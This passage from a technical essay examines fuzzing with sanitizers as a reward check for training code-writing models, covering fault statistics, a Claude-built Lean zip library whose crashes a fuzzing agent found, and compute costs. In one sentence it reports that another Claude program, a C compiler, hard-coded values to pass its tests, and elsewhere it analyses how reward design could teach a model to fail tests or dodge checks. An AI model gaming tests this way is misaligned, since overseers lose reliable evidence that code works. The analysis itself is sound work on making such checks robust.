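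Memory and calculation errors made up 557 of the findings, or 4 percent. With resource management and denial-of-service flaws, the total was 1,121, or 8 percent. Zou describes these classes as fuzzing-friendly and most of the remaining 92 percent as semantic and logic flaws.

This 8 percent depends heavily on which languages the projects use. The table combines Zou's counts with his description of the most common flaws in each language. The averages per project are calculated from those counts.

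| Language | Projects | Findings | Findings per project | Most common flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | 2 | Path traversal, forged server requests |
| JavaScript, TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | 1.3 | Code injection, altered object prototypes, forged server requests |
| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | 161 | Access control |
| C, C++ | 39 | 1,925 | 49 | Memory safety, resource management |
| Java and related | 14 | 1,784 | 127 | Access control |
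| Ruby, Python, Lua, Perl and others | 12 | 1,524 | 127 | Access control (Python) |

Only 1 percent of the projects, with 14 percent of the findings, are in C or C++. Zou doesn't give the exact share of fuzzing-friendly flaws for each language, but the totals limit what it can be. Even if all 1,121 such flaws were in C and C++, they would make up 58 percent of the findings in those two languages. If they make up at least half of those findings, as his description suggests, then at most 158 are in other languages, or 1.3 percent of the findings there.

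The contrast arises because a C library that decodes images mostly moves bytes between buffers, where a mistake often means writing to the wrong place, while a web application mostly controls who may see or change what. The web application's language already prevents most memory errors, and an access-control mistake produces a normal response.

We can put these percentages into the earlier formula for the value of a clean run if we assume that each wrong program has exactly one fault. Suppose that 70 percent of programs are correct and the fuzzer finds every fault that can cause a crash. A clean run then raises the probability of correctness to 71.7 percent if c is 8 percent, and to about 85 percent if c is 58 percent, the upper limit for C and C++.

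Larger programs have many faults, and a single crash is enough to fail them. If a program has 49 faults and each has an independent 8 percent chance of being able to cause a crash, the chance that at least one can is 98 percent (1 − 0.92⁴⁹). A crash check would fail almost every such program but give little information about the other faults. Fixing the crashes would leave most of the other faults in place.

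### Why the 8 percent may be too low

NOVA's figure covers only the faults NOVA found, and it found most of its candidates by reading code, which is a good way to find missing permission checks. A fuzzer run on the same projects would have reported almost only crashes and hangs. Neither list gives the true mix of faults, and NOVA's is far from complete. In a test on 14 projects, the model with the most confirmed findings had 235, 185 of which no other model found.

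Earlier fuzzing may also have removed many crashes from NOVA's C and C++ projects, as it probably had from the mature projects in Anthropic's benchmark. Zou notes that by August 2023 OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects, which may have included NOVA's.

Outsiders can't check how far this applies. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* says that Unit 42 hasn't named any affected projects, published any CVE numbers or said when it reported the flaws to maintainers. It also notes that fewer than a hundred projects account for over half of the findings. A few large PHP and Java applications could therefore strongly influence the overall percentages.

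Zou's article promotes a Palo Alto Networks service that blocks attacks on newly discovered flaws, and Theori's report recommends the company's own scanner, so both companies benefit if customers believe that older tools miss most vulnerabilities. The counts may still be right, and the direction of the result agrees with the C++ and Python experiments described earlier, but the exact share deserves little weight.

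### A crash outside the proofs

The lean-zip experiment, mentioned earlier for its lack of false alarms, illustrates what crash-finding can add. Claude both wrote and tested the lean-zip library. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes how Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert the compression library zlib to Lean with minimal human guidance. The new version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved properties of it, with Lean checking the proofs mechanically.

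The main theorem states that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for any input smaller than one gigabyte. A fuzzer can test this round trip on many inputs, but the proof covers every input below that size. The essay argues that a model can learn to satisfy any fixed set of tests but cannot game a proof. As an example, it criticises another program by Claude, a C compiler of 100,000 lines, for hard-coding values to pass the test suite, which a crash oracle would not detect.

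But a proof covers only the statements someone chose to prove. The fuzzing post on kirancodes.me describes how a second Claude agent then attacked lean-zip. The agent ran AFL++ from 359 seed files for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction, raw decompression and compression. It also built separate versions with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, ran Valgrind and static analysers, and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known zlib flaws. The fuzzers found four inputs that caused crashes.

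One of the two underlying bugs was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the structure of a ZIP file. Each entry in a ZIP file records its compressed size, and the parser passed this number to a read operation without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte archive that listed a size of several exabytes would make the program try to allocate that much memory and crash. The standard `unzip` tool checks the size first. Nobody had proved any theorem about lean-zip's parser, so the crash didn't contradict the proofs.

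The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. The runtime allocates n + 24 bytes for an array of n bytes, including 24 for a header. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest value of its type, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime allocates a tiny block and then tries to read up to n bytes of the file into it. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer's standard checks ignore unsigned wrapping, but AddressSanitizer can report the write past the end of the block. A 156-byte archive triggered this bug too.

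The post credits AFL with finding the memory exhaustion. The hand-written files may have helped with the overflow, so the experiment doesn't measure what fuzzing alone would have found. It also covers only one program, which was unusually well checked. Even so, it shows an advantage of the crash oracle, which let the fuzzer detect faults in the archive parser and the runtime without a theorem about either.

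The same experiment suggests that a training system should aim its harness at code that reads a size from an untrusted file and requests memory. Both bugs appeared there, not in the compression and decompression functions that the proofs covered. A harness that passed data directly to those functions would probably have missed both bugs, and a reward that ignored failed allocations would have missed the parser's crash.

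## What fuzzing adds to the cost of a reward

Running a few unit tests on a short program takes milliseconds. A fuzzer can run indefinitely, and the agent that attacked lean-zip ran its fuzzers for about 19 hours. Training needs rewards for hundreds of programs at once, within seconds or minutes, so whoever sets it up has to decide how much fuzzing each rollout gets.

### What each rollout needs

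A fuzzing check needs a harness for every task, an instrumented build and a fuzzing run for every rollout, and a few replays for every crash.

Producing the harness adds little time per rollout because many rollouts share it. *SAFuzz* usually produced one in less than 20 seconds. If training visits each task 50 times and samples eight rollouts each time, a harness that takes 20 seconds to produce serves 400 rollouts and adds 0.05 seconds to each.

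Every rollout needs its own build, which probably takes about one second for a short C program. Sanitizers lengthen the build because the compiler has to generate more code. Serebryany and colleagues found that AddressSanitizer made programs 2.5 times as large on average. In a big project, the system can keep instrumented versions of the unchanged files and recompile only what the model edited.

Replays add little time. Running one saved input five times in fresh processes usually takes less than a second, and only programs that crash need it.

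The fuzzing run takes most of the time. libFuzzer stops at the first crash, so faulty programs often finish early, while a correct program runs for the full time limit. The average run therefore gets longer as the model learns to avoid crashes. Suppose the limit is 60 seconds and a fifth of the rollouts crash after one second. The average run then lasts about 48 seconds, and it rises to 60 seconds once the model has learned to avoid those crashes.

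### How much the sanitizers slow a program down

The 2012 figures in this table come from Serebryany and colleagues. The others come from LLVM's current documentation for AddressSanitizer, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, MemorySanitizer and ThreadSanitizer. All figures are multiples of an ordinary run.

| Sanitizer | Typical running time | Typical memory use |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer, measured in 2012 | 1.73× | 3.37× |
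| AddressSanitizer, current documentation | 2× | depends on allocation sizes |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | "small runtime cost" | no figure |
| MemorySanitizer | 3× | 2× |
| MemorySanitizer with origin tracking | 4.5–6× | 3× |
| ThreadSanitizer | 5–15× | 5–10× |

Origin tracking records where an uninitialised value came from. This helps a person fix the bug, but computing the reward only requires detecting it, so a training system can leave origin tracking off.

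Serebryany and colleagues measured AddressSanitizer on SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of C and C++ programs. Two text-processing programs slowed down the most, by factors of 2.60 and 2.67, because they allocate memory very often and read it one or two bytes at a time. Generated solutions to string tasks may well use memory the same way. The researchers had turned off a feature that records the chain of function calls at every allocation. The feature makes reports easier to read but slows down programs that allocate a lot. A training system can turn it off too, since nobody will read most of the reports.

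Checking only writes would reduce AddressSanitizer's slowdown from 73 to 26 percent. The speedup is not worth it for a reward, because the check would miss every read outside an array, including the one in the faulty version of `largest`.

Valgrind, which needs no special build, slowed the same programs by a factor of 20. Testing that takes one minute with AddressSanitizer would take about ten with Valgrind.

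These slowdowns reduce the number of inputs tested when the system limits a run by time, and increase the processor time used when it limits the number of executions. For example, if an ordinary build of a program handles 2,000 inputs per second, 20,000 executions take 10 seconds without sanitizers and about 20 seconds with AddressSanitizer.

Fuzzing a second build, compiled with MemorySanitizer, would more than double the compute needed. If the system only replays the inputs saved from fuzzing the first build, a few hundred inputs take less than a second even at a third of the normal speed, so most of the added time goes to compiling the second build.

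### Memory for hundreds of programs at once

Memory matters when a system fuzzes many programs in parallel. AddressSanitizer's relative memory overhead is greatest for programs that use little memory. In the 2012 measurements, a ray tracer's memory use rose from 17 to 371 megabytes, while a larger program's rose from 1,684 to 2,098 megabytes.

A short training task usually needs little memory. LLVM's toy example, a program that crashes on "HI!", uses about 32 megabytes according to its log, so 512 such processes would fit into 16 gigabytes.

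AddressSanitizer's quarantine for freed memory can increase memory use considerably. Its default limit was 256 megabytes in the 2012 version. A program that frees 100 kilobytes per run would fill it after about 2,600 runs, and 512 full quarantines would take up 128 gigabytes. Serebryany and colleagues used smaller quarantines on machines with little memory, at the risk of missing more errors that involve freed memory. For short functions, a 16-megabyte quarantine would probably miss very few additional errors and would reduce the total to 8 gigabytes.

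The usual way to limit a program's memory is to cap its address space, for example with the Unix command `ulimit -v`, but this can also break the check. AddressSanitizer maps more than 16 terabytes of address space and MemorySanitizer maps 64, though neither uses more than a small part of it, so a cap could stop every rollout before its first input. If the training system counted that as a crash, every program would lose its reward. libFuzzer's own limit avoids the problem because it counts only the memory in use.

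### The cost of a training step

The processor cost of one training step is

cost per step = rollouts × (build seconds + fuzz seconds) × cores × price.

Here *cores* is the number of processor cores each program uses, and *price* is the price of one core per second. A libFuzzer process runs on a single thread unless the program under test starts more, so *cores* is usually 1.

FALCON's training runs provide realistic numbers for an example. Le and colleagues made 50 passes through 655 tasks, with 64 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task. That makes 512 rollouts per step and about 510 steps, or 261,000 rollouts in total. FALCON ran attack scripts instead of a fuzzer, so the fuzzing example below is hypothetical.

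If building and fuzzing take 60 seconds on one core for every rollout, a step uses about 8.5 core-hours and the whole run about 4,350. At 5 seconds per rollout, a step uses 0.7 core-hours and the run about 363.

Cloud prices vary widely. At an assumed 5 cents per core-hour, fuzzing costs about $218 for the run at 60 seconds per rollout, and about $18 at 5 seconds. The 60-second check costs less than a tenth of a cent per program.

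Whether that is a lot depends on the rest of the training bill. Le and colleagues trained on eight A100 GPUs but didn't report how long a step took. In each step, the model had to write 512 answers of up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) each, and the system then had to update the weights. Somewhere between one and ten minutes is plausible for models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the eight GPUs cost $16 per hour, which gives these totals:

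| Time per step without fuzzing | GPU cost of the run | Added by 5 s of fuzzing | Added by 60 s of fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $136 | 13% | 160% |
| 3 minutes | $408 | 4% | 53% |
| 10 minutes | $1,360 | 1% | 16% |

A few seconds of fuzzing per program adds little to the cost in all three rows, but a full minute can cost more than the GPUs. The percentages would be lower for a larger model, because its GPU cost per rollout is higher and the fuzzing cost stays the same, and higher for tasks that take long to compile.

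### Cost and delay

The formula gives the same cost whether 512 programs run one after another or all at once, but the delay depends on how many cores are available. With 512 cores, a 60-second check adds one minute to each step. With 96 cores, a common number for a rented server with eight A100s, the programs run in six batches, so the check adds six minutes.

If the GPUs wait for the rewards, the delay also costs money. Six minutes per step over 510 steps adds up to 51 hours. At $16 per hour, the idle GPUs would cost $816, nearly four times as much as the fuzzing. Renting 512 cores costs the $218 calculated above and cuts the waiting time to 8.5 hours, or $136. The total is $354, so using the server's own cores would be more expensive, even though they look free. The same holds for a 5-second check. On the server's own cores, six waves take 30 seconds per step and the idle time costs $68,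 while 512 rented cores cost about $18 plus $11 of idle time.

The system can also hide some of the delay by running the fuzzer alongside other work. The fuzzer can start on each program as soon as the model finishes it, while the model is still generating longer ones. Training can also continue with the next batch while the fuzzer works on the previous one, but this means updating the model with rollouts from a slightly older version. Neither method reduces the core-hours needed.

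A group of rollouts still has to wait for its slowest member, so one program that compiles slowly or hangs can hold up the other seven. This is another reason to keep the time limit for each input short.

### What more fuzzing time finds

In the *SAFuzz* experiment, giving the 576 test programs equal time took 336.5 minutes, an average of 35 seconds each. When the researchers varied the budget from 2 to 90 seconds per problem, the number of bugs found levelled off once total fuzzing time passed about 100 minutes. That is about 10 seconds for each of the 576 programs, or 17 seconds for each of the 345 that the predictor didn't set aside.

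The full system took 141.3 minutes and caught 226 bugs, while equal-time fuzzing took 195 minutes longer and caught 245. The 19 additional bugs took about ten minutes each, compared with less than 40 seconds each for the 226. An engineer about to release a program might gladly spend ten minutes to find another bug, but that is too long for a training run that will see thousands more programs with similar bugs.

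The plateau may fall at a different point for other tasks. The researchers ran short Java solutions to algorithm exercises, one at a time, on a six-core machine. A C program starts much faster than a Java program, so the fuzzer can test more inputs in the same time. With a parser for a complicated file format, the fuzzer may need minutes to get past the header.

The flattening is typical of fuzzing. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied almost 300 open-source programs with two fuzzers, using more than four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs in half the time took twice as many machines. But when the time was fixed, the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of additional bugs found. In their example, each further bug found within 24 hours might require doubling the machines again.

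In *Fuzzing*, a set of reading notes on the paper, Reid (2020) quotes its comparison with collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find and each new one is harder. If a collector has 90 of 100 equally common cards, the next new one takes ten purchases on average. With 99 cards, the next one takes 100 purchases on average.

Finding every bug takes longer than collecting every card because some bugs are rarer than others. Suppose a program has four faults, triggered by one input in a thousand, ten thousand, a hundred thousand and a million. By the earlier formula for missed faults, a 95 percent chance of finding each takes about 3,000, 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million inputs. At 1,000 inputs per second, that means 3 seconds, 30 seconds, 5 minutes and 50 minutes. Each fault takes ten times as long to find as the one before. Coverage guidance can shorten these times greatly, but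 Böhme and Falk found exponential growth with coverage-guided fuzzers too.

This is better news for training than for security testing. A security team wants bugs that nobody has found yet, which take a lot of computation to find, while a reward mostly needs to detect the same few mistakes, such as a missing length check, in one new program after another. Böhme and Falk's results suggest that finding known bugs again takes little computation, and that adding machines speeds it up in proportion.

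If a system has time to spare, varying the search may help more than prolonging it. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* predicts from a mathematical model that twelve different fuzzers running for a month will find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. In training, the system can get some of the same variety without extra compute by changing the maximum input length, mutation settings and random seed between steps.

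### Running the unit tests first

The easiest way to reduce the amount of fuzzing is to fuzz only the programs that pass their tests. In the C++ study by Mahmud and colleagues, 764 of 3,967 programs passed, so this rule would have avoided four fifths of the fuzzing. The reduction shrinks as the model improves and more programs pass.

*SAFuzz* reports that generated unit tests took 68.6 minutes for the test set, and that the tests and the SAFuzz tool together took 148.1 minutes. Fuzzing therefore added about 80 minutes, compared with 141 minutes when the tool ran alone.

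The system can skip fuzzing programs that fail a test without changing their reward if that reward is zero anyway. But if programs get partial credit for tests, skipping the fuzzer can give a worse program a higher reward than a better one. Suppose the reward is the share of tests passed multiplied by the crash term, and the system assumes that programs it didn't fuzz don't crash. A program that overflows its buffer but passes all five tests crashes under the fuzzer and gets 0. A program with the same overflow that also fails one test never reaches the fuzzer and gets 0.8. Training would teach the model to fail a test. To prevent this, the system can either drop the partial credit or fuzz every program that would otherwise earn some.

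### Giving risky programs more time

*SAFuzz* saves most of its time with its predictor, which estimates the probability that a program is faulty. It skips programs below a threshold of 0.3 and divides the total time among the rest in proportion to their probabilities. With 120 seconds to share, three programs with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 would get 80, 40 and 0 seconds. In the experiment, a solution with a deliberately slow algorithm got 71 seconds, and the ordinary solution to the same problem got 27.

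The predictor wrongly skipped 33 buggy programs. That is acceptable as a one-off loss, but in training the model would get a full reward for any buggy program the predictor misclassified as safe, because the fuzzer would never run on it. Fuzzing a random share of the skipped programs would limit this.

The proportional rule also makes a program's budget depend on the other programs in the batch. A moderately risky program gets much less time in a batch with seven risky programs than in one with seven safe ones. Estimating one risk per task and giving all of that task's rollouts the same budget would make the reward more consistent.

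The 141.3 minutes of fuzzing time don't include the cost of the prediction. *SAFuzz* uses a 480-billion-parameter model to read every program. If each reading takes 2,000 tokens at 30 cents per million, reading the 261,000 rollouts in the FALCON example would cost about $157. That might be worth paying to shorten a check that costs $218, but not one that costs $18.

GreenFuzz, an older system that *SAFuzz* uses for comparison, predicts risk only from measurements of the code, such as its length and number of branches, which take almost no computation. In the same experiment, GreenFuzz reduced the fuzzing time to 242.9 minutes and caught 232 bugs.

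### Stopping when coverage stalls

*SAFuzz* also ends a run early if coverage hasn't increased for a set time. According to the *SAFuzz* paper, GreenFuzz used a similar rule to end long fuzzing campaigns 6 to 12 hours early and missed fewer than 0.5 bugs on average.

Short functions are a harder case because their coverage stops growing almost immediately. Program B, which copies a field of up to 255 bytes into a 64-byte buffer, has only a few branches. A good seed corpus reaches all of them before the first mutation, so the early-stopping timer starts immediately. But the overflow needs a length byte of at least 65, and such a value reaches no new branch before the crash, so the fuzzer has to keep running after coverage has stopped growing to find it.

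Setting a minimum number of executions solves most of this problem. If the fuzzer always runs at least 5,000 inputs, it has less than a 1 percent chance of missing a fault that one input in a thousand triggers, and the system still saves time on programs whose coverage stalls early.

### Replaying saved inputs

The cheapest check is the shared replay described earlier, which runs each generated program on inputs collected beforehand by fuzzing a few programs for the same task. libFuzzer can merge these inputs and keep only those that add coverage. If 300 inputs remain and the program handles 1,000 per second, the run takes 0.3 seconds. With a one-second build, the whole FALCON example would need about 94 core-hours, or less than $5, mostly for compiling.

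Replaying saved inputs leaves out the search for new ones. The saved inputs exercise the branches of the programs that produced them. If a new rollout treats lists longer than 500 numbers as a special case, and no earlier program did, the collection may not contain a list that long. A fuzzer would detect the new branch as soon as an input reached it and could generate more inputs from that one, but a replay only runs the inputs already saved.

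The model may also overfit to a fixed set of inputs. Le and colleagues accepted this risk with FALCON's attack scripts because writing new ones at every step "would be costly". Each task has 400 rollouts, so reusing one set takes 1/400 of the writing that a new set for each program would. They suggest regenerating the scripts from time to time. Doing so every ten passes through the tasks would mean writing five sets instead of one, which is still 1/80 of the writing needed for a new set per rollout. FALCON improved held-out results even with fixed scripts, so the loss was tolerable there, but nobody has measured how much new scripts would have added.

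A fuzzing system can refresh its inputs more easily because it doesn't need a language model to write them. At each step, it could fully fuzz one rollout per task and add the new inputs to the collection for the next time that task comes up. This would take about an eighth as much compute as fuzzing every rollout, plus the compute for builds and replays.

Checks that avoid fuzzing can still be expensive. In Le and colleagues' comparison, having GPT-5.2 judge the source code cost about 14 times as much as FALCON's full verifier, which consults a model only about undecided cases. Only the ratio is usable, because the paper's figure of $1.23 per example for judging source code implies an implausible price of several hundred dollars per million tokens.

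### Fuzzing a random sample

The last way to save compute is to fuzz only some of the passing programs, chosen at random. Fuzzing one in twelve for 60 seconds each takes as much compute as fuzzing all of them for 5 seconds each. Because the choice is random, the model can't learn to avoid the check.

Fuzzing a random subset of the rollouts in a group adds noise to the reward. If two rollouts contain the same overflow and the system fuzzes only one, the other still gets the full reward. It is better to choose whole tasks and fuzz all their passing rollouts, so that the update compares programs that went through the same check.

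The formula for missed faults can be used to compare fuzzing all 512 programs in a step for five seconds each with fuzzing a sample of 43 for sixty seconds each. Suppose every program contains a fault that one input in 10,000 triggers, and each program runs 1,000 inputs per second. The short runs find the fault in about 201 programs, or 39 percent, while the long runs find it in nearly all 43. For a fault that one input in a million triggers, both options find two or three. If inputs are independent, short runs on every program are therefore at least as good as long runs on a few.

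Coverage guidance can reverse this. If the fuzzer must get through several nested conditions to trigger the fault, the first five seconds may find nothing in any program, while a full minute reaches the fault regularly. Which kind of fault is more common depends on the tasks. To find out, a system can fuzz every passing rollout for 5 seconds, then fuzz all the passing rollouts of a few randomly chosen tasks for another 55. The short budget is enough if the extra time turns up hardly any crashes. If it turns up many, the harness probably needs better seeds, which take less compute than longer fuzzing.
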